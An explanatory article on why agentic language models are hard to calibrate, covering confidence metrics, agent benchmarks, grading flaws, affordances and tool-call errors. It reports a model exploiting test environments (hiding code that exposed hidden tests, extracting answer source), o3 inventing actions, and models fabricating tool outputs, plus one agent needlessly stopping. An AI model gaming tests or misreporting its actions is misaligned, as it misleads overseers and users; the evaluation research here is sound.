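# Why agentic language models are hard to calibrate

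## What calibration means for a model that acts

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. A weather service is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when it forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Researchers test language models the same way, by asking a question, asking how sure the model is, and checking the answer against a key. An agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and reading the results. The test is harder to set up for an agent, partly because an agent can be wrong about more things and partly because it is often unclear what counts as right.

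The AI researcher Alexander Doria made an early complaint of this kind in April 2025, just after OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model that could search the web and run code while answering. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, a blog post that collects cases of o3 making things up, including actions it could not have taken. Doria thought that o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were both disappointing because they opened a new category of model that was "not a chat anymore". In his view, their affordances (the actions a setup makes possible for the agent or its user) were undefined, people did not really know how to use them, and their agentic abilities were "still badly calibrated".

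Doria was broadening a theory from Nathan Lambert's *OpenAI's o3*, published on his newsletter Interconnects. Lambert suggested that OpenAI might have trained the model on a large volume of answers graded by another language model, as well as on mathematics and code that a program can check, and that this softer grading caused the odd hallucinations. Doria's version also includes the situation of use, in which the product did not make the model's purpose clear and its users had not settled on one. Ben Hylak, whom the programmer Simon Willison quotes, had a similar problem with o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. He had mistakenly used it like a chat model, and did better once he treated it as a "report generator" that needs plenty of context at the start. One reader, commenting under a copy of Mowshowitz's post, thought o3 itself was confused, because it seemed to him unsure of what it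 was, who the user was and what the interaction was for.

Doria's remark is a few sentences on social media about two models that their makers have since replaced, and none of this was measured. The remark is still a useful starting point, because "badly calibrated" can mean two different things when a model acts.

### One bug, four terms

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a login service that returns an error. The agent's model only produces text. A harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions, permissions and memory. In *The Harness Is The Product (and Other Hot Takes)*, Beckett (2026) describes harnesses as the integration layer, which covers tool calling, the user interface and the orchestration of the agent's work.

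The harness gives the model a list of its tools, which here are a file search, an editor and a way to run the tests. The model writes a request to search for the error message. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Through further requests, the model opens a file, changes two lines and runs the tests. One fails, so the model changes a third line, runs the tests again and reports that it has finished. This sequence fits Willison's (2025) definition of agents as language models "calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The trajectory is the ordered record of every message, tool call and result in the attempt.

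Tools carry different risks. Chip Huyen's guide to agents, which Willison summarised in January 2025, divides them into read-only actions, which gather information, and write actions, which change something. Searching the login service's code leaves the service unchanged, while editing the code changes it and deploying the edit affects everyone trying to log in.

### Calibrated confidence and fitting behaviour

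If the coding agent says it is 90% sure of each of its fixes but only half of them work, its confidence is badly calibrated in the statistical sense. People also call an agent badly calibrated, as they might a colleague, when it misjudges how much to do, when to ask or when to stop. Without reporting any wrong number, it might rewrite the whole login module when the developer wanted one line changed, ask permission before opening each file, or stop while a test is still failing.

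Doria's remark is closer to this second complaint, about behaviour that does not fit the situation. Most published measurements concern confidence, largely for a practical reason. Researchers can score confidence with a number from the agent and a pass or fail verdict, but to score behaviour, someone has to decide what behaviour would have fit the situation.

Sasson's *model changes are system changes* describes a workflow meant to produce a daily digest of newsletters from an email inbox. It worked with GPT-5.4. With Gemini Flash 2.5, the agent stopped at once, reported that it had no direct access to the mail, and asked for instructions, even though the harness and tools were already in place. Sasson's reading is that GPT-5.4 treated the environment as something it could act in, while Gemini treated it as underspecified. This is one person's anecdote, but stopping was a mistake here only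 because the agent had the means to reach the inbox. Without them, asking for instructions would have been right, and continuing could have produced an invented digest.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated while pursuing goals that are misaligned with what the user intended. Calibration still matters for behaviour, because a sensible choice about whether to act depends on both the chance of success and how much harm a failure would do. Suppose a correct fix saves the developer an hour. If a wrong fix goes straight to the live service and takes ten hours to repair, deploying is worthwhile only when the chance of success exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. If a colleague reviews the fix first, so that a wrong one wastes only a quarter of an hour, proposing it is worthwhile above 20%. An agent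 with a well-calibrated confidence of 72% should therefore propose the fix but not deploy it. The 72% is the agent's own estimate, but the hours, and whether the agent may deploy at all, depend on the developer's circumstances and wishes, which the agent may know very little about.

### Three ways to score a probability

If an agent attempts ten tasks, states 80% confidence on each, and succeeds on five, its overconfidence is its mean stated confidence minus its success rate, or 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30.

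Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the same kind of gap within groups of tasks with similar confidence. The researcher sorts the tasks into bins by confidence, finds the absolute difference between mean confidence and success rate in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of tasks. Here all ten tasks fall into one bin, so ECE is also 0.30. The two measures can differ when an agent is too confident on some tasks and not confident enough on others. If it is 30 points too confident on half its tasks and 30 points too low on the other half, its overconfidence is zero, but its ECE is 0.30 as long as the two halves fall into separate bins.

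The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome of each task, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Each of the five successes contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each of the five failures contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the average is 0.34.

A second agent attempts the same ten tasks, succeeds on the same five, and reports 50% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because exactly half its tasks succeed, and its Brier score falls to 0.25. But its estimates don't help a developer who wants to know which five fixes to check, because they are the same for failures and successes.

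AUROC measures what is missing. The initials stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, but the quantity is easier to grasp as a contest between pairs. Take every possible pair of one success and one failure, and find the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. Both agents so far tie on all 25 pairs and score 0.5. (The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print counts strict wins only, which would give these two agents 0. Half credit for ties is the usual convention, and the one that makes 0.5 mean chance.)

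Two further agents on the same ten tasks complete the picture.

| Stated confidence | Successes | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on all ten | 5 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.5 |
| 50% on all ten | 5 of 10 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 80% on five, 20% on five | 4 of 5, 1 of 5 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| 95% on five, 85% on five | 5 of 5, 0 of 5 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 1 |

The agent in the last row has the worst ECE and the worst Brier score, but a developer who had watched it for a while could still use it very well by accepting the fixes it rates at 95% and rejecting those it rates at 85%. The developer could also correct its confidence scores by replacing each one with the success rate observed at that score. This correction can't make the agent that gives 50% to everything more useful for choosing between fixes, because all its fixes would still have the same score.

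The Brier score responds to both faults. Write p for the true probability of success and c for the stated one. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) uses the fact that the expected squared error is the sum of the variance of the outcome, p(1 − p), and the squared gap, (c − p)². If p is 0.5 throughout, this is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 for the first agent and 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 for the second. The gap term is zero only when c equals p, so an agent scored this way does best by reporting the true probability. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. Reporting the true probability does not reduce the variance term. That term shrinks when the agent can tell likely successes from likely failures, as in the third row, where p is 0.8 or 0.2 and the variance is 0.16. It also shrinks when the tasks are easy. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time and always states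 95% has a Brier score of about 0.05, even though its stated probabilities do not separate successes from failures, so Brier scores from different sets of tasks are a poor basis for comparing agents.

Calibration and discrimination can also change independently in real systems. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, Rabanser and colleagues found noticeably better calibration in the recent ones. Discrimination generally improved on a set of simulated customer-service tasks but not on a set of general research tasks. The measurable part of Doria's complaint is therefore partly out of date, but a user deciding which results to check still depends on discrimination, which has improved less evenly.

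Using AUROC for agents also requires choosing which pairs to compare. An agent that attempts each of several tasks many times might recognise the hard tasks but be unable to tell which attempt at a given task is going wrong. A single pooled AUROC mixes these two abilities, so Hathidara computes it between tasks and again within each task, comparing successful and failed attempts at the same one.

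### From "I know" to "I succeed"

Work on this kind of self-assessment began with question answering. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict whether they could answer a free-form question correctly. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know", and stressed that it is about the model itself, since different models know different things. They tried asking the model for a percentage in words and adding a value head, an extra output that gives the probability without writing any text.

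Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, extend the idea to P(IS), the probability that I succeed. Where P(IK) asks whether the model knows the capital of France, P(IS) asks whether it can fix this bug through a series of file edits, shell commands and test runs. In their notation,

P(IS) = P(an agent built on model M succeeds on task t | I),

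where I is the information available at the moment of asking. It might be the bug report alone, or the report with the code, half a trajectory or a finished patch. The "I" in "I succeed" is a little loose, because the agent that gives the estimate may be a separate copy of the model with a different prompt.

The paper's opening example follows a repair like the one above. Before starting work, the agent estimates a 72% chance of success. Partway through, an agent monitoring the work estimates 78%. A reviewing agent that sees the finished patch estimates 92%, and another reviewer, told to look for faults, estimates 85%. The patch fails. That single failure doesn't show that any of the four estimates was wrong, since even a patch with a 92% chance of success fails about one time in twelve. The evidence that the agents are poorly calibrated is the systematic overconfidence the paper reports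 across many tasks.

The disagreement between the figures also doesn't mean that any of them is wrong. Suppose an agent will fix 40 of 100 bugs and gives each a 40% chance beforehand. It is calibrated. It then sees that 50 of its patches pass the tests. Suppose 36 of those are correct, along with 4 of the other 50. If the agent now gives 72% to the patches that pass and 8% to the rest, it is still calibrated, and its Brier score drops from 0.24 to about 0.14. New information should spread the estimates apart in this way. Experiments are needed to determine whether agents use the information this well.

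A reported P(IS) therefore means little unless we know how it was obtained. *Blind Spots* (2026), which compares small and frontier models on tasks in a computer terminal, showed each model only the written instruction before the work began and took the mean of five estimates. Kaddour and colleagues also asked before the work began, but let the agent read through the code first. Hathidara asks at every step, given the history so far, how likely the whole attempt is to succeed. He asks about the outcome rather than the step because a long task has many valid routes, so whether a particular step was right often has no definite answer. P(IS) can also be estimated without asking the model. One method tested in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) averages the probabilities the model assigned to the words it produced along the trajectory, then uses a fitted curve to turn that average into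 a chance of success.

All of these definitions depend on the meaning of "succeeds", which a benchmark's designers decide, sometimes badly. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in their customer-service benchmark because earlier work had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous specifications. Measured calibration then improved for many agents, because some had been confident and correct but marked wrong. In coding, tests at least give a definite result, but for writing and design, where quality is a matter of judgement, Kaddour and colleagues concede that calibration becomes ill-defined.

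To estimate its chance of success on a real request, an agent has to estimate three things: what it can do in this setup, such as read the server logs or run the tests; what the developer wants, including limits the developer never wrote down; and whether its planned actions will achieve that. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of having the access it needs, a 90% chance, given access, of reading the request correctly, and a 90% chance, given both, of producing a patch that works. Its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. On a coding benchmark that supplies the tools and the tests, the agent has little doubt about access or intent. If it learned to say 90% there and says 90% again to the developer with the broken login service, it is overconfident by about 17 points, even though 90% is still the right estimate for the patch itself.

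## What tests of chat answers leave out

Calibration tests on chat answers are simple to run. The model gets a series of unrelated questions, each in an empty conversation, and answers each one once with a stated probability. A few thousand graded answers are enough to compute ECE, the Brier score and AUROC. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) point out in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* that researchers have mostly tested confidence methods on single answers like these.

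Very little of this applies to the agent repairing the login service. By the time it reports how sure it is, its context holds the bug report, several files, the output of failed tests and its own earlier guesses, some of them wrong. A search may have timed out, or the developer may have replied halfway through with a detail that changes the task. The agent's edits also persist, so if it damages a configuration file early, every later test runs with the damaged file. Because the bug has no answer key, the fix is judged by tests that somebody had to choose.

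Benchmarks for agents recreate some of these conditions. In τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, a language model plays the customer while the agent looks up and changes records. For the airline tasks, the grader replays the agent's tool calls in a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the one a reference solution would produce. The two must match exactly, so a single unnecessary change to a booking fails the attempt. An attempt also fails if it reaches the step limit, however close it was to succeeding. On 40 of the 114 retail tasks, the grade also depends on another language model's judgment. These rules are reasonable, but a different designer could have chosen others that would have given the same attempt a different outcome.

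### Moving chat methods to trajectories

Bouchard and Chauhan tested whether the confidence methods developed for chat still work under these conditions. They used five models: GPT-4o mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. The 478 tasks came from the airline, retail and telecom parts of τ²-bench and the multi-turn part of BFCL-v4, a function-calling benchmark. Each model made one main attempt at each task with random word choice turned off, and the methods had to predict whether it had succeeded. Success rates ran from 5% to 80%, depending on the model and dataset.

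The method that needs the least computation uses the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words as it writes. For a chat answer, the researcher multiplies or averages them. A trajectory has many turns, so the researcher must also decide which words to count and how to combine the turns. Bouchard and Chauhan counted only the words in each action (a tool call or a message to the user) and left out the reasoning before it. To score the whole trajectory, they tried using the first turn's score, the last turn's, the lowest and the mean. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, the mean gave an AUROC of 0.725, while the first turn gave 0.228, meaning that higher confidence tended to go with failure. Of 240 results for this family of methods, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5, although only 21 were below it by more than sampling error could explain. No single rule worked everywhere, partly because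 confidence in the steps does not combine in a simple way into confidence in the task.

Other methods check whether repeated runs agree. For a chat question, the researcher can compare the answers, but for an agent it is less obvious what to compare. Bouchard and Chauhan had each model attempt every task three more times, with some randomness, and compared the closing messages, the kinds of action taken, and the outcomes, as judged by a separate language model. Comparing only the first action was close to useless on τ²-bench, because agents there nearly always begin by writing to the customer. Comparing the set of tools used, or the judged outcome, worked much better.

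Agreement between attempts can mislead because an agent may fail the same way every time. On τ²-bench, the judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs where both attempts had succeeded, but also in 40% of pairs where both had failed. GPT-4o mini solved only 11% of the telecom tasks, so in most of its pairs both attempts failed, and the AUROC of judged agreement on those tasks dropped to 0.342.

The remaining family is self-assessment, in which the model reads the transcript up to its last action, along with the rules and tool descriptions, and judges whether the attempt succeeded. Its confidence is either the probability it assigns to the word "TRUE" or a probability it states outright. The "TRUE" probability had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 on BFCL-v4, depending on the model, and 0.23 to 0.66 on the airline tasks. Competence at the task did not explain the spread, since Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3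 both solved 74% of the airline tasks but had AUROCs of 0.36 and 0.66. Across both kinds of probability, ECE ranged from 0.05 to 0.56.

| Method | Extra work per task | Mean AUROC of the best variant | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | None | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Self-assessment | One model call | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement between closing messages | Three more attempts | 0.603 | 0.832 |
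| Agreement between actions | Three more attempts | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Agreement between judged outcomes | Three more attempts and three calls to a judge | 0.686 | 0.868 |

The averages in the third column use the best-performing variant of each method for each model and dataset, which favours methods with many variants. Agreement between actions had four variants and agreement between judged outcomes had one, so the first method's small lead means little. Word probabilities came second to last despite having twelve variants.

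The estimates are also quite uncertain. A typical 95% interval extended 0.10 either side of the estimate, and 0.17 for the eight combinations of model and dataset with fewer than 20 successes or 20 failures. On the 50 airline tasks, the best agreement method beat the best self-assessment for all five models, but the difference was clear only for Qwen3.5-9B. Bouchard and Chauhan therefore treat most rankings as descriptive, and conclude that transfer from chat is often useful but uneven.

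One of their side results suggests that even "useful" should be understood in a modest sense. They tested how well the number of tool calls alone predicted success, on the assumption that a struggling agent makes more of them. On the airline tasks, this count separated successes from failures better than any of the confidence methods did for three of the five models. For Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 0.72, against 0.585 for the best confidence method. With 50 tasks, these gaps could be noise, but a confidence method should predict success better than a count of tool calls does.

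### Reliability as four properties

Four of those five models are small, and a developer choosing an agent in 2026 would probably consider larger ones. The reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues covers commercial models, up to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in its conference version. They draw on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures have serious consequences, and split reliability into four properties. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with rephrased instructions, failing tools and changed data formats. Predictability is whether a user can tell from its confidence when it will fail. Safety is how rarely it breaks rules and how little harm follows when it does.

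Each agent ran five times on every task in two benchmarks. One was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The other was the 26 airline tasks left in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, after the researchers dropped the faulty ones.

Rabanser and colleagues score consistency by taking the share p of runs that succeed on a task and computing (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds on all five runs, or on none, scores 1, while one that succeeds on three of five scores 0.04. Scores were low for every model, even though the researchers turned off random word choice wherever the model allowed it. Asking each question only once cannot reveal this inconsistency, which affects how confident a well-calibrated agent should be. If an agent repairs the login service in three runs out of five, it should state 60% confidence before it starts, even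 if it fully understands the bug.

Robustness is the success rate under altered conditions divided by the success rate under normal ones. Most agents lost little when tools failed or data formats changed, but several did noticeably worse on GAIA when the instructions were rephrased casually, with typos and abbreviations. The tool-failure test injected a fault into 20% of calls, but in the procedure as printed, the software around the tools then retries up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery respectively. The agent would have to handle an error itself in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

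To measure predictability, Rabanser and colleagues had each agent review its whole conversation after finishing and rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They reminded it in the prompt to consider errors along the way, unclear instructions and unreliable information. They chose this method because people who use commercial models through standard interfaces usually can't see word probabilities and have no labelled data for training a separate predictor. They report one minus ECE, AUROC, and one minus the Brier score, and use the last as the overall predictability score.

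Anthropic's Claude models were generally the best calibrated. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.5 was especially well calibrated, and Opus 4.7 was the only consistently underconfident model. On the airline tasks, all the agents were severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models had improved, though modestly. Rabanser and colleagues also checked whether discarding an agent's least confident attempts raised the success rate among the rest. It helped somewhat for most models on GAIA, particularly Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5. On the airline tasks, it worked no better than discarding attempts at random, except for a modest gain with Opus 4.5 and 4.7. Discrimination on customer-service tasks has therefore improved over the generations, but it started from almost nothing, and 26 tasks is a small sample for judging a trend.

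The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because an average would hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1%. Over 24 months of model releases, the overall score rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both.

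### Choosing what counts as success

An evaluation by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the capabilities of AI models, is an extreme example of how much a score can depend on the rule for success. METR was estimating the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a human would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time, not how long the agent can run.

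GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

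METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, since several of the most informative long tasks then had no data left. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR states that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result.)

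The choice of how to count exploits, which affects an agent's time horizon, would also decide whether the agent looks calibrated. Suppose an agent states 70% confidence on each of 100 tasks, solves 50 honestly, passes 20 more by exploiting the tests, and fails 30. If exploits count as successes, the agent is perfectly calibrated. If they count as failures, it is overconfident by 20 points, and if the researcher discards them, by 7.5. The agent's stated confidence is the same in each case, but the result depends on whether the researcher treats the 70% as a forecast of passing the tests or of doing what the user asked.

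Faulty grading causes the same problem even when agents are honest. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard coding benchmark, consists of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects, each with hidden tests that a correct repair should pass. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. That figure is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected problems that were hard for models. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the 500, and the review did not cover the other 362.

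In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the bug report never mentioned, so solutions that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things nobody had asked for. One bug report described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.

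OpenAI also found signs that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled a parameter from the software's release notes that the tests required but the task description did not spell out. An agent that remembers such details may be right to expect to pass, but its confidence is still a poor guide to how it will do on a developer's private code, which it has never seen.

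OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. A review led by AI agents and checked by a researcher found 27.4% of the tasks broken, while human engineers found 34.1% broken. The company estimated the share at roughly 30%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

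Some tests in SWE-bench Pro reject correct work, and others check so little that an incomplete repair passes. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agent-led process did so in 4.1%. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory.

Tests that reject correct repairs make an agent look more overconfident than it is, while tests that pass wrong repairs make it look less overconfident. Suppose an agent states 80% confidence in each of 100 repairs, and 80 are correct. If the tests reject 20 of the correct repairs as well as the 20 wrong ones, the measured success rate is 60%, and a calibrated agent appears overconfident by 20 points. A developer who then lowered the agent's stated confidence to 60% would make its calibration worse. Now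 suppose only 60 repairs are correct, but the tests also pass 20 of the wrong ones. The measured rate is 80%, and an overconfident agent appears calibrated.

Grading errors that cancel out in the success rate still lower the measured AUROC. Suppose an agent assigns a 90% chance of being correct to each of 50 correct repairs and 10% to each of 50 wrong ones, separating them perfectly. If the grader misjudges ten repairs in each group, the number of passes stays at 50, but the measured AUROC falls from 1 to 0.8. Part of the weak discrimination in studies of agents could therefore come from the grading. Bouchard and Chauhan warn that errors in benchmark grading limit the score any method can reach.

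### The case for chat tests

Chat tests avoid much of this trouble. A short factual answer is much easier to grade than a software repair, although the answer key can be wrong too. Each question usually takes one model call, so a researcher can ask thousands, whereas the agreement methods above needed three further attempts at every task and still produced wide intervals. Chat tests are also easy to repeat, but when a task includes a simulated customer, part of the variation between runs comes from the customer. When Bouchard and Chauhan held the conversation fixed in a small check on the airline tasks and resampled only the agent's next action, AUROC was at most 0.59.

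Chat tests are worth keeping mainly because they separate the model from its harness. METR believes that a harness's prompts and a task's exact wording can influence how often a model cheats. Rabanser and colleagues used one harness per benchmark and acknowledge that another could have given a different reliability profile. Bouchard and Chauhan had every agent write its actions as ordinary text, because the tool-calling interfaces that most products use did not expose comparable word probabilities. GPT-4o mini performed similarly either way on the retail tasks, solving 36.8% in text and 40.4% through tool calling. But in a preliminary run, Qwen3.5-9B rarely produced a usable call through the tool-calling interface, so comparing its confidence with another model's there would have partly measured which model's output suited the software.

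A good result in a chat test is still weak evidence about an agent. Comparing closing messages, the method closest to chat practice, had the lowest average in the table above. A closing message is often only the agent's own account of what it did, and two runs can both end with a message reporting a completed refund when the agent made the refund in only one of them. An agent may also hold an accurate belief and fail to act on it. Chat tests are more useful as a control. If a model is well calibrated on questions about the login code but overconfident when it repairs the same code with tools, the developer can look first for the cause in what the second test added, such as the tools, the long history or the grading.

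## What an agent can do in a given setup

To estimate its chance of fixing the login service, an agent has to know what it can do there. What it can do depends on the harness as much as on the model. The same model can read the server logs in one product but can't open a file in another. Doria calls these possible actions affordances, a term from psychology that designers later gave a second meaning, which also matters here.

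### Possible actions and apparent ones

In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), the psychologist James Gibson used "affordance" to mean an action that an environment offers an animal. For example, a ledge as high as an adult's knee is a place to sit for an adult but not for a baby. An affordance depends on both the animal and its surroundings, and it exists whether or not the animal notices it.

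Donald Norman brought the word "affordance" into design with *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988) and shifted the emphasis to what a user perceives as possible. A flat metal plate on a door suggests pushing and a handle suggests pulling, so people pull a handle even on a door that only opens when pushed. William Gaver's *Technology Affordances* (1991) distinguished whether an action is possible from whether anything suggests that it is. A hidden affordance is a possible action that nothing suggests, and a false affordance is a suggested action that isn't possible.

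Both can occur between the harness and the agent or between the agent and the developer, because the agent depends on what the harness shows it and the developer depends on what the interface shows.

| | For the agent | For the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden affordance | It could read the server logs, but no tool description mentions them | The agent can open a browser, but nothing on the screen indicates this |
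| False affordance | The tool list includes a deployment tool whose password has expired | The agent offers to watch the service overnight, but it stops running when the session ends |

Ordinary software shows many of its limits through its controls. A button usually has a working function behind it, and a greyed-out button means the function is unavailable for now. But a text box accepts any sentence. A developer can type "fix the login bug" or "phone the hosting company" into the same box, whether or not the model can reach the code or a telephone. The reply is also text, so a report of a phone call that never took place can look exactly like a report of one that did. The few controls around the box don't always help. Lambert complained in Interconnects that o3 would search the web even when he had not switched search on. Users have to guess the limits from their experience with other products.

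### How a model learns what its tools accept

An agent's actions are also text. Ronacher explains in *Better Models* (2026) that training teaches the model to write its tool calls in a particular format, which the harness recognises and acts on.

The model can write a tool call when no software is there to recognise it. It can then write a plausible result, since a result usually follows a call. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes earlier models frequently writing both the call and the output as if a shell or database had run.

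A model has to infer what it can do from its training with particular tools, the tool descriptions in its context, and the results of its calls, each of which can mislead it.

Pi, a coding harness, has an edit tool that accepts several replacements in one call, each consisting only of the old text and the new text. Ronacher, a software developer, found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added a field of their own, such as `requireUnique` or `matchCase`, and Pi rejected the call. In the rejected calls he inspected, the old and new text were correct to the byte. Older Claude models did not have this problem, and neither did the OpenAI Codex models he tried. Ronacher traces the problem to training.

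Ronacher reproduced the fault by continuing a session from another user's transcripts, in which the model had already read files and diagnosed a problem before writing an edit. Opus 4.8 failed around 20% of the time in that session, but he could not reproduce the fault by asking for a single edit in a new conversation. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the failure rate. Turning on Anthropic's strict mode, which seems to stop the model from writing fields the tool's definition doesn't permit, eliminated the failures in his runs. A harness can't always use strict mode, because Anthropic limits the complexity of tool definitions.

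Ronacher hypothesises that Anthropic trained the newer models in Claude Code, its own coding harness, or something very similar. Claude Code's edit tool takes one old string, one new string and an optional setting that replaces every match. Ronacher read Claude Code's minified code and found that it also accepts several alternative names for the same field and silently drops fields it does not recognise. A model trained there would still earn its reward after adding a stray field, so training would do little to remove the habit. The model might also have learned that an edit can include one optional field. Pi's format has no such field, so the model would have to make up a name each time, which would explain why Ronacher saw dozens of different names instead of one.

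This is one developer's report. The 20% comes from a single session, Ronacher gives no count of attempts, and only Anthropic knows how it trained the models. Pi's format may just be hard to write, since the stray fields appear right after a long block of code that the model has to put in quotation marks. But older models managed it, which favours his explanation. The software that runs a model can also cause bad tool calls. In August 2025, Willison quoted a notice in which Anthropic blamed a faulty software rollout for malformed responses and tool-calling problems with Claude Opus 4.1 over 56.5 hours. A fault like that seems less likely here, because the problem affects two new models on one tool format, and only after a certain kind of history.

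One could test the hypothesis by keeping Pi's format and adding a single optional field with a documented name. If Ronacher is right, the models should use that field and mostly stop inventing others.

Ronacher had found at Opus 4.5's release that it adapted very well to unfamiliar edit tools, and he had expected newer models to continue in that direction. If his explanation is correct, more training in one harness can make a model better at the task but worse at using another harness's tools. An agent that had learned in Claude Code how often its tool calls succeed would then overestimate how often they will succeed in Pi. This usually does little harm here, because Pi returns an error and the model tries again.

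### When a tool is missing

Tool descriptions ought to correct wrong assumptions from training, because the developer writes them for the specific setup. In *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025) tested whether models notice when their tool list lacks a tool they need. They turned 906 free web services into tools, had GPT-4o write requests that required them, and checked the requests by hand.

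The Fail-TaLMs benchmark has 1,749 examples. In 575 of them, the model has everything it needs. In another 599, the researchers removed a necessary detail from the request, so that "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" became "What is the weather?" In the last 575, they removed a necessary tool instead. They asked each model whether it had the right tools, or enough information, and it could answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Both "no" and "I don't know" counted as noticing the problem.

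| Model | Noticed the missing tool | Noticed the missing detail | Success with nothing missing | Success with a tool missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70% | 42% | 67% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 18% | 68% | 28% |
| Llama 3 405B | 2% | 11% | 53% | 24% |
| Llama 3 70B | 36% | 19% | 31% | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Qwen 72B | 3% | 8% | 54% | 15% |

All these models date from 2024, and their makers have replaced them. The results are still informative because general ability was such a poor predictor of whether a model detected a missing tool. GPT-4o performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet when nothing was missing, but it almost never detected when something was. The largest Llama model detected far fewer missing tools than the middle-sized one.

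A model could score well on this test by expressing doubt every time, so false alarms matter too. When nothing was missing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet expressed doubt 6% of the time and GPT-4o never did. Treating the answers as a two-level confidence score gives an AUROC of 0.82 for Claude and 0.53 for GPT-4o, where 0.5 is chance, so Claude's answers clearly drew on information in the tool list.

Even so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers were often vague. Treviño and colleagues separated missing tools that an ordinary person could easily replace, such as a calculator for adding 1 and 1, from those a person could not, such as a rocket simulator. For the irreplaceable tools, the model detected the gap in 85% of cases, but it answered "no" in only 9% and "I don't know" in the other 76%, even though the list of tools was in its context.

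Its rate of noticing fell to 54% for the replaceable tools. Some of the missed cases may not be mistakes, because a model that can add 1 and 1 does not need a calculator. Gibson defined an affordance as depending on the animal as well as the surroundings, so removing a tool removes the action only if the model can't perform it some other way.

The success rates should also be read with some caution. GPT-4o graded each attempt by majority vote over five votes, based on the request, the tool outputs and the final answer. When the necessary tool was missing, the grader had less to check the answer against, so a made-up but plausible answer could have passed. GPT-4o passed 11% of the tasks that lacked an irreplaceable tool, and it isn't clear how many of those answers were true.

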